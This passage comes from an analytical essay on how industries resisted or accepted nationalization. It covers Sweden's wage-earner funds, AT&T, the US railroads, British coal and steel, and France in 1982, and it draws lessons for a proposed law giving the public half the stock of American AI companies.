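| 1983 law | All employers pay the payroll charge, and companies with larger profits pay the tax | The same, but new money stops after 1990 and no fund may hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company |

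The most important change, in 1981, required the funds to buy shares on the stock market, so shareholders who sold to them received full payment. But the 1981 version also made every company pay, including small ones that the earlier plans had exempted. Meidner later considered this a disastrous mistake, because it gave thousands of small-business owners a reason to fight the funds.

*Socialists at the Gate* (Westerberg, 2020) uses the archives of the Swedish Employers' Confederation to reconstruct its campaign against the unions' plan. At first the confederation looked for a compromise, and a business working group suggested voluntary funds in which each worker would own an individual share. In 1980 business representatives presented their own model to a state commission, but they withdrew it two months later because they had concluded that offering an alternative made the dispute look technical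 and gave the unions' plan some legitimacy. After that they refused to negotiate. Small business owners had demanded this from the start, partly because they doubted that the large companies would defend them.

The 1982 campaign relied on the idea that people form political opinions by listening to someone they trust. The confederation trained 250 of its staff and 400 executives, who then trained about 8,000 business owners at 200 local meetings. Its public relations firm, Burson-Marsteller, recommended sending material to hairdressers, dentists and taxi drivers because they talk to many people every day. The manager of the pop group ABBA led an organization called People Against the Funds. The employers also quietly helped opponents of the funds inside TCO, the main white-collar union body, which decided in 1982 to take no position.

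Westerberg estimates that business organizations spent about 35 million kronor on the 1982 campaign, well below earlier estimates of 55 to 100 million. Adjusted for inflation and the country's population of eight million, even his lower figure would be very roughly $800 million in the United States today, or ten times what all the AI super PACs spent on the 2026 midterms.

Between September 1981 and August 1982, voter opposition to the funds rose from 38 to 57 percent, while support fell from 27 to 15 percent. The Social Democrats still won the September 1982 election. Voters ranked the funds sixth among the issues, well behind jobs and the economy, and trusted the party on both.

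On October 4, 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched through Stockholm to parliament, in what was then the country's largest demonstration. The employers' leaders deliberately stayed in the background. Their confederation paid 78 percent of the organizing committee's costs, but they chose Gunnar Randholm, a businessman from the rural region of Småland, to lead the march. The committee banned chanting and sent out patrols to pick up litter. It later gave parliament 533,702 signatures. The confederation's lobbyist reported privately that he and his colleagues had written at least part of nearly half the opposition's speeches in the final debate.

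Parliament passed the law that December. During the debate a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a poem that called the funds "bullshit".

The employers kept up their resistance after the law took effect in 1984. The European Commission of Human Rights dismissed their legal challenge in 1985, but non-cooperation was more effective. Westerberg (2022), in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, recounts that the main owner of the clothing company H&M rejected a board member proposed by one fund, and that people who worked for the funds were shunned. The funds behaved much like ordinary investment companies, and by the end of 1991 the five together owned 2.6 percent of the Stockholm stock market.

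The Social Democrats won again in 1985 and 1988, and the funds survived until a centre-right coalition took office in 1991 and abolished them with its first bill. The government put their assets, about 20 billion kronor, into scientific research and venture capital, partly so that a later government could not bring the funds back. One of the venture capital companies later invested in private schools and hospitals. In 1984 the economist Milton Friedman had warned the employers' information director that such laws were "extraordinarily difficult to reverse", and reversing this one took eight years.

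### Whether the Swedish campaign changed the law

Scholars disagree about what drove the 1983 protest. The historian Jenny Andersson argues that it was part of a prepared plan for large-scale privatization, which she traces to a business fund created in 1940, rather than a popular uprising. Westerberg thinks the march needed both the anger of small owners and the confederation's money. Randholm had written to the business organizations in July 1983 asking for a national protest, which supports Westerberg's view that pressure came from below. But Randholm also sat on the confederation's board, so he was not an outsider. Ilja Viktorov argues that the confederation used the issue of the wage-earner funds to unite its members during an internal quarrel over wage bargaining.

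The timing also limits what the campaign can have achieved. The unions and the Social Democrats gave up the compulsory transfer of shares in 1981, a year before the employers' most expensive advertising and two years before the march. Earlier business conferences may have contributed, but Feldt and the party's leader, Olof Palme, already thought Meidner's plan too radical and feared that it would lose them votes. The 1982 campaign could have influenced the 8 percent limit and the 1990 deadline for new money, which came later.

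The campaign's most lasting effect was probably on the opposition parties. In the 1970s the Liberals had wanted some kind of profit-sharing fund and were willing to negotiate with the Social Democrats. By 1982 they had stopped seeking a deal. Carl Tham, a leading Liberal at the time, told Westerberg that the employers' campaign made the party drop the question. Without that change, the 1991 coalition might have kept the funds in some form.

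### A gradual transfer compared with a one-time tax

Meidner's original plan and the Sanders bill both give the public new shares and pay the existing owners nothing. They differ in speed, which affects who pays and how opponents can respond.

Suppose a company earns an annual profit equal to 10 percent of its market value and gives the funds new shares worth 20 percent of that profit. The funds gain 2 percent of the company in the first year, leaving the private owners with 98 percent. The private owners keep 98 percent of their previous stake each year after that, so after *n* years they own 0.98 to the power *n* of the company. Their stake falls below half in the 35th year.

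| Annual profit as a share of company value | Years until the funds own half, at 10% of profit | Years until the funds own half, at 20% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 34 | about 17 |
| 10% | about 69 | about 34 |
| 5% | about 138 | about 69 |
| No profit | never | never |

The last row matters most for AI companies. Meidner's plan would have taken nothing from an unprofitable company, however highly investors valued it. The Sanders bill would take half the stock of a loss-making AI lab at once. But Sanders's share would stop at half, while Meidner's funds had no upper limit.

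A slow transfer gives opponents more chances to reverse it. Sweden then held elections every three years. Under the 2 percent example, the funds would have held less than 6 percent of a company after one term, so a new government could have abolished them without much disruption. The Sanders bill would give its opponents a single deadline to fight over. If they missed it, they would have to persuade Congress to sell or give back $7 trillion of stock while households were expecting a yearly payment from it. Even the far smaller Swedish funds were awkward to unwind. The state auditor estimated that restructuring their investments too quickly had cost three billion kronor.

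Sanders himself proposed the gradual method during his 2019 presidential campaign. Large companies would have issued some shares each year to funds run by their employees, until the funds owned 20 percent. His current bill drops the gradual approach, so it is more frightening to shareholders but harder for a later government to undo.

### Which of these advantages AI companies have

The sugar company and the banks could put their message in front of customers every day, and AI companies can do this even more easily. OpenAI could show a notice to everyone who opens ChatGPT. TikTok tried something similar in March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok urged its users to call their representatives, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and some members treated the flood of calls as evidence of the app's power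 over its users. An AI company that used its chatbot to argue against nationalization would invite the same suspicion.

Customers might respond better to a warning about privacy. Australians who disliked the idea of officials handling all their bank accounts had a personal reason to object to nationalization, and people who tell a chatbot about their health or marriage could feel the same about the government owning it. This argument would be strongest against full state ownership and weaker against a fund that held shares but had no access to conversations.

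AI companies would get less help from their staff in a campaign against nationalization than the banks did. The banks had employees in almost every town, and those employees feared for their careers. The AI companies' researchers work mostly in a few large cities, and they have less reason to campaign because they could easily find other work if they disliked a state employer.

The AI companies also have no obvious equivalent of Gunnar Randholm. The Sanders bill's revenue threshold exempts small businesses. The Swedish unions' early plans included a similar protection, but it was dropped in 1981. AI companies could still look for small owners among people with retirement savings, or argue to small businesses that Congress would lower the threshold later. Neither group would feel as directly threatened as a Swedish shopkeeper who had to pay the new charge.

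AI companies would probably have enough time to fight a nationalization law. Tate & Lyle had ten months between the proposal to nationalize sugar and the general election, and Australia's banks had 28 months between Chifley's announcement that he would nationalize them and his defeat. American AI companies have known the text of the Sanders bill since June 2026, and it has little chance of becoming law before 2029. Executive action can leave companies almost no time to respond, as when the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms.

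The United States also holds a national election every two years, so a slow-moving bill must survive at least one. An election helps an industry only if a party that can win is on its side. The British Conservatives and the Australian Liberals opposed state ownership on principle and expected this to help them win office, and Sweden's centre-right parties eventually took the same position. American AI companies can't rely on either major party to do the same, since politicians in both have raised the idea of public ownership. If both parties' candidates in 2028 favoured some public share in AI companies, voters who wanted the industry to stay fully private would have no major-party candidate to vote for.

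## Industries that compromised and industries that lost

Companies that can't count on a friendly party winning the next election can try to bargain with the government they have. America's telephone and railroad companies did this around the First World War, and kept their property but accepted more regulation. Britain nationalized its coal and steel companies and France nationalized its banks, though some of the owners won a higher price, a delay or a later reversal.

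### AT&T's bargain

Competitors had cut AT&T's share of American telephones to about half by 1907, when bankers installed Theodore Vail as its president. Vail bought up rivals, dropped the company's opposition to price regulation, and ran advertisements about the nuisance of needing two telephones to reach everyone in town (Janson and Yoo, *The Wires Go to War*, 2013).

By late 1913 Vail faced two threats. The Justice Department was questioning his purchases under the antitrust laws, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson disclosed on December 1 that the Post Office had been studying a takeover of the telegraph and telephone systems since June.

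On December 19 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the attorney general a letter now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its stake of roughly 30 percent in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies whenever the federal regulator objected, and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. President Wilson wrote that day that he found it "very gratifying that the company should thus volunteer" (Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*). The next day Congressman David Lewis introduced a resolution on postal ownership of the telephones, but Burleson met Wilson on December 23 and came away reluctant to press the issue.

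The letter settled an antitrust dispute, so AT&T may not have meant it as a defence against nationalization. Janson and Yoo find that the letter drew Wilson's interest away from public ownership, but Wilson had already written that regulation usually worked better than ownership. AT&T fought nationalization separately, with speeches, a point-by-point rebuttal of Lewis, and 34 pages of its annual report. It argued for a private monopoly under government regulation, which gave legislators who distrusted the company an alternative to a takeover.

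AT&T gave up Western Union and promised to limit its expansion, but it soon regained some of its freedom to expand. The attorney general loosened the promise in 1914, and from 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. Janson and Yoo think the promise still slowed AT&T's purchases more than most historians believe.

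### A year under the Post Office

The bargain did not prevent a wartime takeover. In June 1918, with telegraph operators threatening to strike, a congressman introduced a resolution letting the president take control of the wires. Wilson endorsed it, the House passed it by 222 votes to 4, and he signed it 19 days after it was introduced. Congress limited the power to the duration of the war because many members suspected, correctly, that Burleson wanted to keep the wires for good.

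Vail chose to cooperate. When he discussed compensation with Burleson, he said, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson had expected a selfish autocrat, but he came to treat Vail as a confidential adviser and left AT&T's managers in charge. Shareholders kept receiving dividends. Some people at the time believed Vail had wanted the takeover. Kingsbury later denied this and said both congressional committees had refused to let him into their hearings.

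Eighteen days after the armistice, Burleson drafted a statement for Wilson urging Congress to buy the systems. In Burleson (1918), *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, he valued AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion and said the public saw the expected cost as the main obstacle. He answered that the government could raise money more cheaply than the companies, and that the saving on interest and dividends would pay for the purchase in about 25 years. If the government borrowed at 4 percent, this would require an annual saving of about 2.4 percent of the price, or $29 million for the Bell System.

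Congress did not buy the telephone and telegraph systems. Postmaster General Burleson raised telephone rates, and thousands of operators in New England went on strike in April 1919. Janson and Yoo conclude that the unpopular rate increases defeated the federal effort to take over rate-setting from the states. The government returned the wires at the end of July. Prices were rising throughout the economy, so private managers would probably have wanted higher rates too, but under federal control customers blamed the Post Office.

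American Heritage credits the quality of Vail's service with keeping the telephones out of the Post Office. Good service may explain why few customers demanded public ownership in 1913, but it didn't prevent the takeover of 1918. AT&T benefited from the takeover. Burleson had encouraged competing companies to merge, and in 1921 Congress released AT&T from its promise about buying rivals, allowing purchases that the regulator approved.

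### The railroads and the Plumb Plan

The government took over the railroads on December 28, 1917, after congestion held up war supplies. Congress guaranteed the companies their average income from the three years before. Wages and other costs rose faster than freight rates, and the Treasury lost more than $1 billion over 26 months.

Railroad workers had gained higher pay and stronger unions under federal control and wanted to keep both. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the railroads with bonds and lease them to a new corporation. The president, the railroads' managers and the other employees would each choose five of its 15 directors. The employees and the government would share any surplus. Unlike the Sanders bill, the Plumb Plan would have paid the owners and given the workers a direct say in running the business.

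Miners' and farmers' organizations supported the plan. The railroad executives opposed it, and critics compared it to Bolshevism in a year of mass strikes and anarchist bombings. A separate investors' association pressed Congress for a secure return. It represented insurance companies and savings banks that held railroad bonds, so it could present the fight as a defence of ordinary people's savings.

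Congress, which Republicans had controlled since 1919, wrote a compromise. The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to their owners and required the federal regulator to set rates that would earn them about 5.5 to 6 percent on their property. In exchange, a company that earned more than 6 percent had to hand over half of the excess. It also needed permission to issue stock or abandon a line, and a new federal board would hear wage disputes. The House approved the final version by 250 votes to 150 and the Senate by 47 to 17.

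The railroads gave up far more than AT&T had, but they recovered some of it in 1933, when Congress repealed the profit-sharing rule after years of litigation.

Federal control of the railroads gave public ownership its largest group of American supporters, because nearly two million railroad workers had experienced it and many preferred it, but it also turned shippers and taxpayers against the idea. Federal control of the telephones mostly hurt support for public ownership, because higher rates affected every customer and the operators gained too little to campaign for it. Both experiments took place during a war and a burst of inflation, so neither is a fair test of how a peacetime takeover would have gone.

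### British coal

Britain's coal owners avoided nationalization in 1919 but eventually lost. Most members of a royal commission favoured public ownership of the mines that year, but the government declined to act. The owners spent the next two decades in bitter disputes over pay, including the lockout of 1926. In 1938 a Conservative-led government nationalized the coal still in the ground for £66.45 million and left the companies to mine it.

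In January 1945, Robert Foot, the chairman of the association of Britain's coal owners, offered a compromise in which a central board would press inefficient companies to improve while ownership stayed private. Two months later, a committee of the industry's own mining engineers reported that British methods had fallen far behind those abroad, and that the mines needed reorganization on a scale separate companies could hardly manage. In July, Labour won a majority of 146 seats after promising to nationalize coal.

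After that the owners could bargain only over the price. An independent tribunal set the price of the collieries at £164.66 million, which the government paid in its own bonds. The government took over the mines on January 1, 1947, and they stayed public until 1994. Foot's plan resembled AT&T's position in 1913, but AT&T made its offer while its service was respected and the president was undecided.

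### British steel, nationalized twice

The steel companies were harder to nationalize. They were profitable, had few strikes, and gave little help to the board the government set up in 1946 to supervise them. In 1947 a senior minister, Herbert Morrison, negotiated a plan with them for stronger supervision without public ownership, but the cabinet rejected it.

Parliament passed the law nationalizing steel in November 1949. The Conservatives in the House of Lords had used their power to delay bills, and the government agreed not to take over any company until after the next election. By the time it took the companies over, in February 1951, it had a majority of six. The list of companies had also shrunk, from 107 in the first draft to 80.

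The government bought the companies' shares and left the companies intact, with their own names, managers and boards. This made the law easy to undo. The Conservatives won office eight months later, stopped any reorganization, and from 1953 sold back every company except the largest, Richard Thomas and Baldwins. A fund that held half the stock of each AI company would also leave the companies intact.

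Labour returned to power in 1964 with a majority of four. Two of its own members opposed nationalizing steel again, and the government put it off. After the 1966 election gave Labour a majority of nearly 100, the government took over about 90 percent of Britain's steelmaking capacity in July 1967 and kept it for 21 years. The party, the policy and most of the companies were the same in 1965 and 1967, so this is unusually good evidence that the size of the majority mattered.

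### France in 1982

François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981 after promising to nationalize banks and major industrial groups. His Socialists won an outright majority in the National Assembly a month later. According to Time's *The Premier outlines a sweeping blueprint for Socialist reform*, François Ceyrac, a spokesman for big business, called the nationalizations "an economic absurdity", but the Assembly approved the government's whole programme by 302 votes to 147.

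One target, the banking group Paribas, tried to shrink what the government would get. In October 1981 its chairman, Pierre Moussa, let control of its Swiss and Belgian businesses pass to friendly foreign shareholders. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that half the group's banking profits came from uncooperative foreign interests, so the state might end up with a much smaller institution.

Most of the other resistance was about price. The government first proposed to pay the average share price over the previous year. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, wanted profits and assets to count as well. The law of December 1981 therefore gave half the weight to the average share price from 1978 to 1980, a quarter to the company's net assets, and a quarter to ten times its average profit.

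Opposition members of both chambers took the law to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down a French law before it takes effect. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982) accepted nationalization itself. Parliament had judged it necessary, and the judges would overrule that judgment only if it was obviously wrong. They also accepted payment in bonds that the state would redeem over 15 years. But they rejected the law's method of valuing the companies, which used old prices without correcting for inflation, ignored the assets and profits of subsidiaries, and denied shareholders their 1981 dividends. The judges held that the rest of the law could not stand without the valuation, so the government had to start again.

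The new formula took the highest monthly average share price between October 1980 and March 1981, before the election could depress it. It added the 1980 dividend and raised the total by 14 percent for inflation. For the electrical group CGE, that meant 406.40 francs plus 25.50, multiplied by 1.14, or about 492 francs a share. Dailly, Chérioux and Fourcade (1982) calculated the amounts in the table for a committee of the conservative-led Senate, in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale chargée d'examiner le projet*.

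| Industrial group | December 1981 law, francs a share | Revised law, francs a share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGE | 334.07 | 492.36 | +47% |
| Thomson-Brandt | 251.20 | 306.98 | +22% |
| Saint-Gobain | 156.18 | 174.61 | +12% |
| Pechiney | 114.46 | 124.25 | +9% |
| Rhône-Poulenc | 136.00 | 121.06 | −11% |

Dailly and colleagues put the overall increase at about 25 percent, including the banks, and at about 23 percent for the five industrial groups. When those five are weighted by size, the same figures give an increase of only about 13 percent. CGE's shareholders gained roughly 1.1 billion francs from the ruling, while Rhône-Poulenc's lost about 340 million. The committee still considered the new prices too low. It cited a valuation by the American bank Merrill Lynch of 876 francs per CGE share, though much of its information came from the companies' managers, who had good reason to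 want a high figure.

The ruling also delayed the government by about six weeks, according to the newspaper report *France's Right rejoices* (1982). The judges objected to an exemption for three banks owned by cooperatives and mutual societies, so the government added them to the list of banks to be nationalized, although the prime minister called nationalizing them absurd. Vessillier, in *Financial aspects of nationalisations*, put the cost of compensation at almost 10 billion francs in 1983 alone.

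The right won the 1986 election and began selling the companies, starting with Saint-Gobain and Paribas. The Los Angeles Times' *French Plan to Privatize Banks, Other State Firms* describes a second round, which followed in 1993 and included Rhône-Poulenc. The former shareholders had already taken their bonds, so they benefited only if they bought shares again.

### Nine cases compared

The table sets these five industries beside the three public campaigns and the American steel seizure of 1952.

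| Case | Governing majority | Reputation and finances | Compensation | Courts | Time available | Visible allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1913–1919 | None for permanent ownership | Respected service, profitable | Purchase proposed, never voted | Did not decide it | Six years | Most newspapers | Private, regulated |
| US railroads, 1917–1920 | None for permanent ownership | Unpopular, financially weak | Bonds proposed | Did not decide it | About a year | Bondholders, shippers | Private, heavily regulated |
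| British coal, 1945–1947 | 146 seats | Bitter labour relations, outdated mines | Tribunal price, in government stock | No power to block | 17 months | Few | Nationalized until 1994 |
| British steel, 1945–1967 | 146, then 6; nearly 100 in 1966 | Profitable, few strikes | Paid for shares | No power to block | Over five years before 1951 | Conservatives, House of Lords | Nationalized, mostly sold, nationalized again |
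| French groups, 1981–1982 | Outright majority | Mixed | Bonds, increased after ruling | Blocked the first law | Nine months | Opposition parties, Senate | Nationalized, sold from 1986 |
| British sugar, 1949–1951 | 146, then 6 | Familiar brand, profitable | No bill | None involved | Ten months to the election | Conservatives, shopkeepers | Private |
| Australian banks, 1947–1949 | Both houses | Profitable, blamed for the Depression | Offered | Struck down the law | 28 months | Staff, Liberals | Private |
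| Swedish companies, 1975–1991 | Lost in 1976, regained in 1982 | Strong exporters | None at first, market price later | Rejected the challenge | Eight years to the law | Small owners, centre-right parties | Weak funds, later abolished |
| US steel, 1952 | President acted alone | Profitable, in a wage dispute | Not settled | Ended the seizure | Eight weeks to the ruling | Newspapers, business | Returned |

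Whether the government had a secure majority best explains which industries were nationalized. The governments that took over British coal, British steel (twice) and the French companies could pass a law, stay in office until it took effect, and satisfy or ignore the courts. Sugar escaped when the government's majority shrank, and the Australian banks escaped because the courts intervened. In the United States, Congress never approved permanent government ownership of any of the three industries. Sweden fits this pattern less well, because its government did pass a law, but only after removing the compulsory transfer of shares.

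This pattern is close to a truism, because a government with enough votes, time and legal power can nationalize almost anything, but it still helps show where resistance worked. Owners won by surviving until an election, by finding a court that could overturn the law, or by giving wavering members of the governing side a reason to hold back.

Reputation and profits are poor predictors of whether an industry avoids nationalization. The railroads and the Australian banks were unpopular and stayed private, while the profitable British steel companies were nationalized twice. A poor reputation may matter more for whether an industry is later privatized. The Conservatives sold steel back within a few years but kept coal nationalized for almost half a century, partly because few investors would have wanted the mines.

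The length of the fight doesn't separate winners from losers either. Steel had more than five years before its first defeat, while sugar needed only ten months to win. It mattered more whether a friendly party won an election in that time. Visible allies helped the banks and the Swedish employers, but steel also had strong allies, who could delay and reverse the takeover but not prevent it.

Every government in the table that took permanent ownership of companies paid their shareholders. The early Swedish plan, which would have transferred stock without payment, never became law. Payment gives shareholders a reason to settle in return for a better price, as the coal owners did, though it does not make a takeover popular.

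Nine cases can't establish any of this firmly. Even if each of the six conditions had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. Three of the nine involve the same British government, so they aren't independent. Historians also remember dramatic fights better than proposals that died in committee, which may be the most common way for a company to stay private. Constitutions also differ between countries. For example, no British court could have stopped the coal law.

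### Where AI companies stand

The governing majority is much less of a threat to AI companies than it was to the industries that lost. Labour and the French Socialists had both promised voters nationalization and won, while neither American party has made such a promise. But AI companies can't safely rely on this, because Congress needed only 19 days to approve the telephone takeover in 1918, and an AI disaster could produce a similar vote.

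AI companies are unpopular, as the railroads were, but investors value them far more highly. The Bell System's property was worth about 1.6 percent of America's yearly output in 1918. Anthropic alone, at its listing value of $1.5 trillion, is worth about 5 percent. Burleson's plan for paying off the telephone system would not work for Anthropic, because it relied on saving the dividends that private owners collected, and Anthropic pays none. The cost of buying AI companies therefore protects them from a government purchase for as long as their share prices stay high.

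The Sanders bill offers no payment, and no successful case in the table supports that approach. Governments have seized companies without payment after revolutions, but they did not have to defend the seizure in independent courts and at a free election. If Congress offered to pay, the French case would probably be the better guide. Shareholders would sue over the valuation, and they might win a great deal of money but still lose their companies.

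AI companies do not have staff across the country, as the Australian banks did, or small owners who feel threatened, as Sweden did. But they could follow the example of the railroads' investors by speaking on behalf of pension funds and savers.

AI companies could also compromise. AT&T offered to stop buying rivals, the practice its critics most objected to, and the railroads accepted limits on their profits and rates. Accepting binding tests before release would be closer to those concessions than OpenAI's proposed 5 percent stake. Any offer would also have to come early. The coal owners made theirs only six months before an election that left them able to bargain only over the price.

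None of the nine industries told the public that its own product might kill everyone. Governments have occasionally taken over a business because they thought its product was dangerous. Britain bought the breweries and pubs around Carlisle in 1916 to keep munitions workers sober, and in 1946 the US Congress made nuclear material and the plants that produced it government property. But the brewers did not share the government's alarm, and there was hardly any private nuclear industry to object. An AI executive who has warned of catastrophe can't easily argue that the state has no reason to interfere, as Tate & Lyle could about sugar. The same warning could make voters afraid to let a government control the technology, so its effect on a campaign is hard to predict.

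The speed of AI development has no close parallel either. Britain could spend years reorganizing its coal mines because the coal would still be there. The telephone system is the nearest comparison, and Janson and Yoo conclude from its return to private ownership that governments struggle to oversee industries that change quickly and need heavy investment. If a takeover interrupted an AI laboratory's work for a year, competitors might overtake the models the government had bought.
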